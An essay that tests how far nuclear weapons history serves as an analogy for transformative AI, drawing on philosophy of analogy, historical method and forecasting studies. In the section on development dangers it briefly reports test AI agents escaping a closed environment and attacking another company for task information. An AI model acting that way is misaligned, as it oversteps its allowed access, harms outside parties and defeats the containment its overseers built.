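# Nuclear Weapons as a Historical Analogy for Transformative AI

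## The bomb, transformative AI and why the two are compared

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody has built it yet, so people who want to foresee its effects reason from older technologies, most often the atomic bomb. People also compare it to electricity, the industrial revolution and even the arrival of aliens. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) mentions a list of 55 comparisons that researchers at Cambridge drew up. But according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), the nuclear comparison has prevailed over the others in government speeches, policy debates and the press.

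### What counts as transformative AI

An AI system counts as transformative if it changes life as much as the shift from farming to industrial society did, regardless of how it scores on tests. The bomb probably does not meet that definition, because it remade war and diplomacy but left most people's work much the same. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) uses the looser term "transformative technology" for one that "changes the shape of human affairs", and the bomb easily fits that description.

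Some people in the industry define a related idea by an AI's abilities instead. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work on its own for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Such a system would very likely become transformative, though perhaps not quickly. AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that people use and improve across most of the economy. The Modern War Institute at West Point, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, notes that earlier ones, such as electricity, took years or decades to spread.

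Today's frontier models, the most capable available, do not meet either definition, but they are closer than earlier models were. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei wrote that AI now produces most of the code at the major AI companies, whereas four years earlier it could barely write a coherent line. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of security flaws in existing software. These are large effects in a few fields, but AI has not yet changed the economy as a whole the way steam did. Amodei expects powerful AI within a year or two if the scaling laws hold, that is, if models keep improving predictably as developers add compute (the computing power that trains and runs them). His company sells AI, which is a reason for some caution about his forecast, and he acknowledges in his January essay that powerful AI could also be considerably further away.

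### The nuclear chronology

The bomb's history supplies the dates that every version of the comparison relies on.

- **1933.** The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then living in Britain, thought of the neutron chain reaction, in which each atomic reaction sets off more than one further reaction. He saw the military use and kept quiet.
- **December 1938.** The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron, which releases energy. Once the news was out, in January 1939, three other physicists arrived at the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another.
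- **August 1939.** Albert Einstein signed a letter, which Szilard had drafted, warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. The American effort that followed stayed for years in a small and badly run committee.
- **1941–42.** Britain's MAUD committee reported that a bomb was feasible. The head of the American committee filed the report away, and it took a visit from Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, to bring its results to his American colleagues. The United States then committed itself to what became the Manhattan Project. By Ord's figures it spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of the work as in the first three.
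- **July–August 1945.** The project tested a bomb in New Mexico on 16 July, the Trinity test. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.
- **1946.** The United States put forward the Baruch Plan, which would have placed atomic energy under an international authority; it came to nothing.
- **August 1949.** The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, four years after Hiroshima, and ended the American monopoly.
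- **1952–55.** First the United States and then the Soviet Union tested hydrogen bombs, hundreds of times more powerful than the Hiroshima weapon.
- **1968.** States began to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957, inspects their civil nuclear plants to check that no material goes into weapons.

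Anyone who compares AI with this history has to choose a matching stage, the date in it that the present resembles, and usually does so without saying so. Choosing 1939 implies that scientists are warning a government that has barely begun to listen, while choosing 1968 implies that everybody knows the technology's dangers and a treaty is within reach. A Russian-language essay published by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval in September 2026 places AI before 1945 because AI has not had its Hiroshima, an event that turns fear into political action. Klyman and Piliero likewise treat nuclear governance as a response to the two bombed cities. If they are right, a plan that copies the institutions of 1968 assumes a public mood that does not yet exist.

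### Who makes the comparison, and for what

The bluntest comparison is about the size of the danger. In 2023 leading AI scientists signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Klyman and Piliero reported in 2024 that Elon Musk had gone further and called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. Such statements don't address whether AI would resemble the bomb in how it spreads, how it might start wars or how it can be inspected.

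Others want institutions. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and his colleagues argued that AI needs an international agency on the scale of the IAEA. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* lists him beside Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who has pointed to the same agency as an example, and Bill Gates, who in 2019 described nuclear technology and AI as rare cases of technologies "both promising and dangerous". António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, has also proposed an equivalent of the IAEA. Altman has also suggested an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which, unlike the IAEA, licenses power plants inside the United States and has no authority over other countries.

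American officials have mostly used the comparison to call for speed. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

Amodei has drawn at least four separate points from nuclear history. At Davos in January 2026, he likened selling American AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Harvey, 2026, *Anthropic CEO*). In his June essay he wrote that AI resets geopolitics "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so". The same essay says a time may come, "perhaps relatively soon", when the most powerful systems look more like nuclear materials that could become weapons. Minval omits that condition and reports that he described the most powerful models this way. For now, he prefers to compare AI with cars,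 aeroplanes and drugs, and he would model its regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration.

His fourth point is about people. In Bloomberg's *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, a June 2026 interview, the presenter asked whether he saw parallels between himself and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the design of the bomb. Amodei said he identified most with Szilard. He called Oppenheimer in some ways a "failure case", because he thinks AI will go well only with checks and balances everywhere and without larger-than-life figures at the centre.

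The critics also differ in their objections. Klyman and Piliero accept several similarities but judge the differences more important, chiefly because so many firms and countries develop AI. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. AI Frontiers argues that a policy modelled on nuclear control is conceptually flawed because AI is general-purpose. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) rejects traditional arms control for advanced AI and proposes other arrangements, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Minval's essay argues that people who want to copy the nuclear order overrate how well it has worked.

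War on the Rocks finds the comparison useful only in part. It warns against leaving enormous decisions to one person, since an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can release a model that later helps others do great harm. But it finds that the comparison breaks down because the president answers to voters and can be impeached, while the executive answers to investors.

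### Six comparisons in one phrase

People who say that AI is like nuclear weapons may therefore mean any of at least six things. Each is a claim about cause and effect, and each could be false while the others are true. For instance, chips might be as easy to control as uranium even if nobody were racing to build AI.

1. **Race.** Fear that a rival will get transformative AI first makes its developers hurry and accept risks they would otherwise refuse, as fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project. The claim fails if the developers are mainly chasing customers, or if the supposed rival is trying to do something else. In 2022 Ord hoped that AI would escape the arms-race dynamic, because the world was not on the brink of total war and AI is not a weapon. Washington's language has since moved towards the wartime model. That is evidence about how officials think, and it may become a cause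 in its own right, but it does not show that anybody is cutting corners out of fear.

2. **Monopoly and deterrence.** The first state to have transformative AI will hold power over the others only until a rival catches up, after which fear of retaliation will restrain both. Amodei supplies a picture of the first phase: a country three years behind in AI could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The second phase is on the mind of the author Sebastian Mallaby, who in Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* appeals to nuclear history to suggest that somewhat stronger Chinese AI might even be stabilizing. Deterrence of this kind requires each side to know roughly what the other has. In 1949 aircraft with paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the Soviet test, and the Modern War Institute doubts that anything comparable would reveal a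 rival's first superintelligent system.

3. **Control of inputs.** A few states can decide who builds transformative AI by controlling a chokepoint, an input that is necessary, scarce and in the hands of few suppliers. For the bomb that input was enriched uranium or plutonium, and for AI it would be advanced chips. Amodei's remark about North Korea takes this for granted. Even Klyman and Piliero, who reject most of the analogy, grant that few actors have the compute to build advanced models and that the United States and China hold more than two-thirds of it. Their objection begins after the model exists. It is software, and if its developer releases it openly, very little can stop others from copying it and cheaply removing its safeguards.

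4. **International control.** Rival states will give up part of their authority over AI to a common body, and that body will be able to check that they keep their word. This is what Altman and Guterres need to be true. The nuclear precedent is weaker than its admirers suppose, if Minval's essay has the history right: South Korea and Taiwan dropped their weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, and India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built the bomb regardless of the treaty.

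5. **Danger during development.** The developers of transformative AI can find out in advance whether the work itself might end in catastrophe. In 1942 physicists on the bomb worried that an explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and they calculated that it could not. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* concedes that AI people have fair reasons to dislike nuclear comparisons but holds that this discipline carries over to any technology. It may not carry over if nobody can do the equivalent sum. In July 2026, as War on the Rocks recounts, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a closed environment found a way out of it and attacked another company, Hugging Face, for information that would help them finish their task. Nobody had decided to deploy them for that. The damage fell far short of a catastrophe, but it came out of a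 test, and OpenAI had built the test environment to prevent exactly such an escape.

6. **The scientists' responsibility.** The people who build a dangerous technology can steer how others use it. Szilard's own life gives evidence on both sides. His letter of 1939 reached the president. In 1945 he organized a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering it a chance to surrender, and the petition, as Secolo Trentino's *Per capire l'intelligenza artificiale bisogna partire da Leo Szilard?* (2026) recalls, did not save Hiroshima or Nagasaki. That November, scientists from the Manhattan Project founded the body that published Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), in the belief that technically trained people have an ethical duty to see to how society applies their work. They had to persuade a government that already owned the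 weapon. AI has grown up in private companies, a situation that Amodei told Bloomberg he considers dangerous and would not have chosen, and so the person with the misgivings may also be the person who decides on the release. That ought to give him more influence than Szilard ever had, unless his investors and competitors leave him just as little room.

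## What makes a comparison between two technologies informative

Each of the six claims about AI and the bomb starts from something that happened with nuclear weapons and expects it to happen again with AI. Philosophers call this an argument from analogy, and it has a standard form:

- The source case has features F and outcome G.
- The target case also has features F.
- So the target case probably has outcome G too.

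In an analogy, one reasons from a known source case (here, the history of the bomb) to a less known target case (transformative AI). *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) uses an everyday example, with a plumbing system as the source and an electric circuit as the target. Someone who knows that water flows faster under more pressure can correctly guess that current increases with voltage.

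An argument by analogy can have true premises and a false conclusion. Logicians have rules that separate valid deductions from invalid ones, but nobody has formulated an acceptable rule for analogies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). Philosophers offer rival accounts of what makes some analogies good.

### Why a long list of likenesses proves little

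Counting the properties that two things share is an obvious way to judge a comparison, but it is reliable only if we know enough about both things. John Stuart Mill held that if two things agree in nine of the ten properties that people have compared, the chance that they will agree in another is 0.9. He still rejected the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that other planets might have life because they resemble the Earth: they orbit the Sun and take their light from it, they turn on an axis, and several have moons. Mill thought people knew too little about the planets to infer their other properties from these similarities.

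Counting likenesses is difficult because there is no clear rule for what counts as one. The bomb and AI both need large, expensive installations, which is a single likeness, but someone keen on the comparison could count it as four by listing power supply, cooling, specialised parts and guarded buildings separately. Mill's arithmetic also treats the known properties as a random sample, when in practice people pick likenesses or differences depending on whether they support or oppose the comparison.

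Many similarities have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", among lines. Swans of the same colour usually live in groups, but nobody would conclude from this that lines of the same length do too.

John Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* lists analogies that looked strong but failed. The dark areas on the Moon resemble seas but hold no water. Because sound waves need a medium such as air, nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light waves needed one too, which they called the ether. The idea lost support after Einstein's theory of relativity.

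Counting similarities has sometimes led to correct predictions. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve similarities between lightning and the electricity in his laboratory, including colour, crooked path and noise. Metal points attracted laboratory electricity, so he guessed that they would also attract lightning. He was right, although he knew of no cause that connected the twelve similarities to this thirteenth. He still wanted the guess tested, and ended his list with "Let the experiment be made." A long list of similarities is a fair reason to run an easy experiment. Nobody can run an easy experiment on transformative AI, so a government that bases policy on such a list is acting on an untested guess.

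### Four accounts of a good analogy

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse shifted attention from the number of likenesses to their causes. She accepted an inference from one likeness to another only if the first property is causally related to the second in the source, and nobody has a compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause operates in the target. She also required that no essential property of the source be known to be missing from the target. Physicists once treated heat as a fluid, for example, because it flows from hot places to cold ones. When they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved, the analogy failed this last requirement.

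Her conditions rule out Reid's argument, since he gave no reason to think that turning on an axis helps to produce living things. But they also rule out Franklin's argument, which was a good one. What is essential also depends on the conclusion being drawn. A bomb explodes and a program doesn't, which is about as basic as a difference can be, but this has no bearing on whether fear of a rival makes developers hurry. Norton adds that a causal link in the source protects against error less than it seems to. Living under water is causally connected with having gills, but anyone who reasoned from fish to whales on that basis would be wrong.

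The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds between two sets of things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. In her theory, a connected set of relations deserves more weight than an isolated feature. The bomb and AI share surface features such as guarded sites and famous scientists. In a race, A hurries because it fears that B will finish first, and B sees this and hurries too. If this system of relations holds in both cases, it deserves more weight than any number of shared surface features.

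Close structural matches can still mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is frozen, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of billions of years ago. But ancient Mars was more likely to have supported life, because cold hinders it. The same problem can arise when comparing the prospects for treaties. Great powers distrusted one another in 1946, as they do now, and this similarity makes the match between the two periods closer but agreement on AI less likely.

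The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes a test for analogies in *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020). The first step is to state exactly how F and G are linked in the source. This shows which features of the source the link depends on, which Bartha calls the critical factors. The next step is to look for each of them in the target. The analogy passes if at least one critical factor is known to be present in the target and none is known to be absent.

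His own illustration comes from geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. If the sides are *x* and *y*, a fixed perimeter means that *x* + *y* equals some constant *c*, so the area is *x*(*c* − *x*). Calculus shows that this is largest when *x* = *c*/2, which makes the sides equal. By analogy, one might guess that of all boxes whose edges have a given total length, the cube has the largest volume. The proof for rectangles used a formula for area, a fixed sum and a test for the maximum of a function. Boxes have a formula for volume, a fixed sum of edges and a corresponding test for functions of two variables. Everything the proof relied on has a counterpart for boxes, so the extra dimension doesn't matter, though it looks like an essential difference, and the guess is a good one (and true).

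Norton thinks all such procedures are misguided. He holds that an inference from one case to another is good when some fact covers both cases, and that we should judge the inference by investigating that fact. In 1610 Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. The points grew until they joined the sunlit part, much as the rising sun on Earth lights mountain tops before the land around them. He concluded that the Moon has mountains and calculated that the tallest was about four miles high. In Norton's account, the inference was justified because sunlight travels in straight lines and casts shadows in both places. The Earth was only a convenient illustration, and a head turning in a room with one lantern would have worked as well.

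Engineers test their analogies by measurement rather than by weighing similarities against differences. When hot gas flows through a cool pipe, it loses momentum by friction and loses heat to the wall. According to the Reynolds analogy, the two processes follow the same law, *f*/8 = *St*, where *f* measures the friction and *St* the rate at which heat passes to the wall. Friction is much easier to measure than heat transfer, so engineers would like to infer heat transfer from friction. They check whether they can by measuring both, and the equation turns out to be roughly right for gases in turbulent flow and wrong for liquids.

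Bartha agrees that successful analogies nearly always turn out to rest on a common fact, but he objects that people often reason by analogy because they don't yet know that fact and are trying to find it. In the nineteenth century, some physicists guessed that atoms give off light at fixed frequencies for the same reason that a tuning fork sounds a fixed note. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, and they were wrong, but the guess was reasonable and led them to make the right kind of measurement.

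Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are mostly at this early stage. Nobody can write down the equivalent of *f*/8 = *St* for them, so Bartha's test is the one they might pass. By his own account, passing only makes the conclusion a serious possibility that deserves investigation. A critical factor that nobody has checked in the target also doesn't count against an analogy, which makes the test easier to pass for any claim about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Bartha's standard seems right for deciding what to research, but a government should want something closer to Norton's before it copies a nuclear policy.

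### What historians and political scientists add

Philosophers usually discuss scientists, who can wait for more evidence, but officials often have to act before it arrives. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May examine how officials use history. One of their cases is the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier at an army base in New Jersey died of a flu that resembled the 1918 strain, which had killed tens of millions of people. President Ford's government set out to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and the government stopped the programme after roughly 40 million vaccinations, amid reports that some recipients had developed a paralysing illness.

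Neustadt and May recommend listing what is known, what is unclear and what is presumed. Whenever a past case comes to mind, they would also list its similarities to the present and its differences from it, before anyone discusses what to do. For the flu, the differences would have included antibiotics, which doctors in 1918 did not have for the pneumonia that often followed. Someone making the list might also have remembered the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, which were far milder. With this method, even a person who likes the comparison has to write down the differences a critic would raise. It also avoids the problem with counting, because nobody adds up the lists.

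In *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of the American decision to fight in Vietnam, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong identified six tasks that analogies perform for officials who adopt them. An analogy helps officials define the situation, judge what is at stake and find a course of action. It then helps them judge how likely that course is to succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries. Lyndon Johnson's advisers mainly compared Vietnam to Korea. In both countries they saw a communist north attacking the south, and America had successfully defended South Korea, so intervention looked necessary and feasible. But China had entered the Korean War when American troops approached its border, so the comparison also discouraged the heaviest bombing. George Ball, a senior official who opposed the war, thought France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was the better guide.

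People compare AI to nuclear weapons for different purposes, and evidence that supports the comparison for one purpose may not support it for another. For example, AI's potential to do as much damage as nuclear weapons is relevant to how much is at stake, but not to whether an inspection agency would work.

### Five tests

The accounts disagree about what an analogy is, but between them they supply five practical tests for any comparison between AI and the bomb.

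A **shared mechanism** is a cause that produced the outcome in the source case and also operates in the target case. Hesse, Bartha and Norton all want something like this. To apply the test, one states the cause in a full sentence, such as "fear of a German bomb made the physicists accept risks they would otherwise have refused", and then looks for direct evidence of the same cause in AI. "Both are races" is too vague to check. A comparison with no shared mechanism may still be right by luck, as Franklin's was, but there is little reason to rely on it.

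A **critical difference** between two cases removes or reverses the cause on which the conclusion depends. Most differences between software and uranium are not critical for most conclusions. But anyone can copy a finished AI model, and this difference is critical for the claim that a few states can control who has a dangerous technology, because it removes the scarcity that made control possible. As the Antarctic example shows, a hindrance present in both cases also counts against the conclusion, even though it makes the cases more alike.

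The **number of independent cases** limits how confident one can be in a comparison. In Aristotle's example of arguing from a single case, war with the neighbouring Phocians was bad for the Thebans, so war between neighbours is bad, so Athens shouldn't fight Thebes. The weak step is generalizing from one war to all wars between neighbours. A scientist can sometimes generalize from one careful experiment because she controls the materials and knows the background conditions. A few governments built the bomb during a world war, without such controls. Cases also have to be independent. The Soviet bomb is poor evidence of how fast a second country can catch up unaided, since Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. Some proposals for AI have more independent cases to draw on. Researchers who want AI developers to manage risk as other dangerous industries do can cite civil aviation,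 medicines and finance as well as nuclear power.

The **matching stage** has to be a date at which the mechanism was already working. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) found that early studies of the analogy mostly looked at the 1940s, while more recent ones often look at the inspections and treaties of later decades. AI had advanced in the meantime, and Hatz remarks that the most relevant comparison might change faster than researchers can finish their studies. The shift could instead reflect bias, if people who want a treaty choose the years in which there was one. Researchers can guard against this by asking what made that stage possible. One study in Hatz's review argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from keeping the bomb from everyone else. Anyone who proposes a similar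 treaty for AI needs to show that comparable conditions exist now or soon will.

The last test is the **purpose** of the comparison. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument about the planets "not unplausible" because Reid claimed only that life there was possible. The argument would have been far too weak to support a prediction that life existed there. The stronger the claim, and the worse the consequences of wrongly acting on it, the better the comparison has to do on the other four tests.

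### Jobs that need less likeness

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, thinks that the common objection that AI and nuclear weapons are too different to compare misunderstands what the comparisons are for. She searched two large databases of scholarly work, a preprint archive and the web for English-language studies that use nuclear history to give advice about AI, and reviewed the 43 that met her criteria. They fall into four groups: the early years of a technology, international strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. She argues that copying a nuclear policy requires close similarity between the technologies, but the studies also use the comparison in three ways that require much less.

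Comparing AI to nuclear weapons supplies a vocabulary, because Cold War strategists' ideas about deterrence and stability help describe a dangerous rivalry even where the facts differ. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power holds back from a bid for dominance because its rivals could sabotage its AI infrastructure. Another group combined a model of nuclear rivalry with a model of companies racing for a patent, and found that spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

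The comparison can also show how plans might fail. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946 because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American superiority permanent, and one study concludes that no country should expect its rivals to accept an AI agreement of that sort. Citing the Soviet spies, Toby Ord argues that key ideas in AI will leak, so developers can't count on secrecy to keep their rivals far behind and leave safety work until just before they reach powerful AI.

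A historical comparison also widens the range of options people consider. In the 1940s serious people, including the physicist Niels Bohr, proposed that nations hand over atomic energy to an international body. Their proposals failed, but a researcher who suggests an international monopoly over computing power today can at least point out that governments once discussed something equally drastic.

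Hatz is right that these are different jobs, and that a difference which invalidates one conclusion may not affect another. But her defence makes the analogy rather too easy to save, because she counts it as a valuable lesson whether a nuclear policy would work for AI or not, so no comparison could fail. Her criteria for choosing studies also favour the analogy. She left out work that made no recommendations for AI or didn't engage closely enough with a nuclear case, so a short paper arguing that nuclear history has nothing useful to offer would probably not have been among the 43. It is therefore unsurprising that the writers she included found the history useful.

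The three uses differ in how much similarity they need. An analogy meant to widen the options needs hardly any, because it only has to show that somebody once took an idea seriously. But this proves very little, since people have seriously proposed many bad ideas. A warning needs much more similarity. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a reason to expect an AI plan to fail only if the same cause, a weaker power's fear of permanent inferiority, would be at work. Such a warning is an argument from analogy and has to pass the same tests as an optimistic one.

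Borrowed vocabulary can carry assumptions. Physicists who compared atoms to tuning forks looked for frequencies in the simple ratios of musical notes because the comparison led them to expect those ratios. They at least had measurements that could prove them wrong. People who discuss AI in terms of first strikes and second-strike forces may go years without noticing that they have assumed each side can see what capabilities the other has.

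Two precautions would address most of this. The first is to state in advance what evidence would lead one to abandon the comparison for a given purpose. The second is not to assume that a comparison that has passed an easy test is also justified for a more demanding purpose. For example, someone who defends an "IAEA for AI" as a way of broadening the discussion can't then cite that defence as evidence that the agency would work.

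The bomb may be the wrong comparison for some questions. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) uses nuclear technology to think about catastrophic risk, the Industrial Revolution for work and productivity, and personal computers, the internet and mobile phones for how people adopt new technology. This division is sensible, but "risk" is still too broad for one comparison, because whether an accident could be irreversible and whether dangerous knowledge will spread are separate questions.

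### A worked example: will the experts see it coming?

Anyone who expects a few years' clear notice of transformative AI is relying on something like the argument that scientists foresaw the bomb years ahead, so experts will foresee it too.

Looking for a shared mechanism requires first explaining why physicists could foresee the bomb. In 1933 Leo Szilard understood the principle of the chain reaction but knew of no element that would sustain one. The discovery of fission made uranium a candidate. Early in 1939 Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained fission by comparing the nucleus to a drop of liquid, an analogy nuclear physicists already used. They suggested that a uranium nucleus might break apart when it captures a neutron, as an unstable drop does when tapped lightly. Niels Bohr and John Wheeler soon developed this idea into a quantitative theory. With that theory and some measurements,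 physicists could begin to calculate whether a bomb was possible.

AI has such a mechanism for the performance of models, but not for the transformation they might cause. Makrehchi reports that scaling laws have continued to predict performance with reasonable accuracy, though he also notes that large models have surprised people with what they can do. A scaling law predicts a score on a measure of performance. No theory yet shows how to work out from that score which jobs a model could take over, still less how the economy would change.

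The critical difference is what counts as success. The physicists had to predict a physical event, and a single explosion on 16 July 1945 showed that they were right. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the whole world, which also depend on how quickly companies reorganize and what governments permit. The physicists' theory would not have helped them predict effects like these, and they didn't need it to, because they were working in wartime for a single customer. Changing the conclusion to "experts will foresee *powerful* AI", in Amodei's sense of a system with certain abilities, avoids this difficulty and makes the argument better. But nobody can yet calculate how much computing power such a system needs, whereas the physicists could at least estimate how much uranium a bomb needed.

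The bomb gives us one independent case of scientists foreseeing a technology. Three physicists thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another in January 1939, but they were responding to the same news, so they don't count as three separate successes. People also remember the bomb partly because it worked. A fair count would include technologies that scientists confidently expected and never got, as well as those that took them by surprise. Even in the case of the bomb, not all scientists foresaw the technology. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine".

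It is also hard to decide which stage of the bomb's history matches AI today. In 1933 one man had the idea and kept it to himself. In 1939, six years before the first test, many physicists were discussing it. By 1942 the people who knew most were working in secret, so experts could foresee the bomb but the public had no warning. Each date suggests a different amount of warning for transformative AI. Historians can say that 1939 was six years before the bomb only because they know when the bomb arrived. To decide whether AI is now at its 1933 or its 1942, we would have to know how far away transformative AI is, which is what the experts were supposed to tell us.

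So the comparison can't be used as a forecast. It gives much better support to the weaker claim that a few experts may see a transforming technology coming years before most people do, and that their warnings deserve a hearing even while eminent colleagues laugh at them. One case is enough to show that this can happen. The weaker claim justifies a government in paying a few competent people to take early warnings seriously, but putting off preparations until the experts agree would be justified only if the forecast were true.

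## How well historical comparisons have predicted

The five tests help sort good comparisons from bad ones in advance, but they don't show how often people who reason from past cases are right. Psychologists have mostly studied how strongly a past case sways people's judgement, but a persuasive comparison can still be wrong. Fewer researchers have compared forecasts with what happened.

### How past cases sway people

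In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether irrelevant reminders of a familiar case change people's judgements. In two of his three studies, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary college players. They rated a player higher when his description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

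In the third study, Gilovich asked 42 political science students what the United States should do in an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive state threatened a small neighbour. Some students read a version with hints of the Second World War and of Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938. In this version, refugees fled in railway boxcars and officials held their briefing in a hall named after Winston Churchill. Other students read a version with hints of Vietnam, in which refugees fled in small boats and the hall was named after Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state during the Vietnam War. These details had no bearing on the crisis, but students who read the Second World War version recommended more forceful action. The sample was small, so the study is better evidence that such an effect exists than of how large it usually is.

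Later experiments with real events found much weaker effects. Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022), in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, had participants read a text that blamed the Second World War on either the harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 or the appeasement at Munich. They then read an invented newspaper article that described American policy in the nuclear negotiations with Iran as either tough or conciliatory, and estimated how Iran would behave. If they had applied the lessons, those who read about Versailles would have expected worse results from toughness, and those who read about Munich would have expected worse results from conciliation.

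Neither the first study, with 132 students, nor the second, with 392 British adults, found this pattern among participants as a whole. Across all four studies, the average effect on predictions was tiny, at 0.08 standard deviations, but it rose to 0.24 among people who knew less about the current situation. This may explain why Gilovich's students were easier to sway, since nobody can have prior knowledge of an imaginary crisis. Nobody has seen transformative AI either, so people thinking about it may be more like those students than like a well-informed newspaper reader thinking about Iran.

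People are quite good at matching a past case to a present one consistently, but more than one set of matches can be consistent. In January 1991, just after the Gulf War began, Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, asked 122 students to suppose that Saddam Hussein was Hitler and to match the other participants. Of the 42 whose answers were complete enough for the main analysis, 21 matched America with 1940s America and President Bush with Roosevelt. Another 13 matched America with Britain and Bush with Churchill, and only eight mixed the two. A similar ambiguity arises with AI. Someone who compares China to wartime Germany will expect the feared rival to turn out to be far behind, while someone who compares it to the Soviet Union will expect it to catch up within a few years. Both comparisons are consistent, so consistency is not a reason to believe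 one over the other.

Survey researchers seem to have published little, if anything, that isolates how the nuclear comparison affects public opinion. They could measure this by randomly assigning people to read the same text about AI with or without the comparison. They have tested other ways of presenting AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran an experiment with a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Participants who saw a positive message about AI's environmental effects became more optimistic about them and less supportive of regulation. This shows that a short message can change opinions on AI policy, but a message about weapons may work quite differently from one about the environment.

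The 2023 statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war was, in effect, a large, uncontrolled test of whether such comparisons affect public opinion. It attracted enormous attention, but *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that prominent warnings of this kind increased public interest in regulating AI. There was no comparison group, so nobody can say how much interest there would have been without them. Even a clear result would only show whether the comparison persuades people. If it doubled support for an international AI agency, campaigners would have a reason to use it, but the agency would be no more likely to work.

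### Forecasting with analogies

*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) reports the most direct test of accuracy. Green and Armstrong wrote short descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguising those that had already happened, and asked experts to predict the outcome of each from a list of three to six. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a confrontation between two countries over a dam.

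Some experts simply made a prediction. The others followed a procedure:

1. They listed as many similar past cases as they could.
2. They wrote down the similarities and differences between each case and the conflict, and rated the overall similarity from 0 to 10.
3. They chose the outcome on the list that came closest to how each past case had ended.

The researchers then took the outcome of the highest-rated case as that expert's forecast, whatever the expert expected. The working paper of the same title, Green and Armstrong (2004), gives the detailed results.

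| How the forecast was made | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all forecasts | 46% |
| Expert thought of one analogy | 38% |
| Expert thought of two or more | 56% |
| Closest analogy known at second hand | 37% |
| Closest analogy known from direct experience | 49% |
| Two or more analogies, and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

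Unaided experts did little better than chance. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes related research on the same kind of task, in which the researchers attributed poor forecasts to the complexity of conflicts, where the parties react to one another many times and change as they do so. Structured analogies improved accuracy in seven of the eight conflicts, though by very different amounts. Accuracy rose from 50% to 92% in the dam dispute but fell from 73% to 57% in the nurses' dispute, the one exception.

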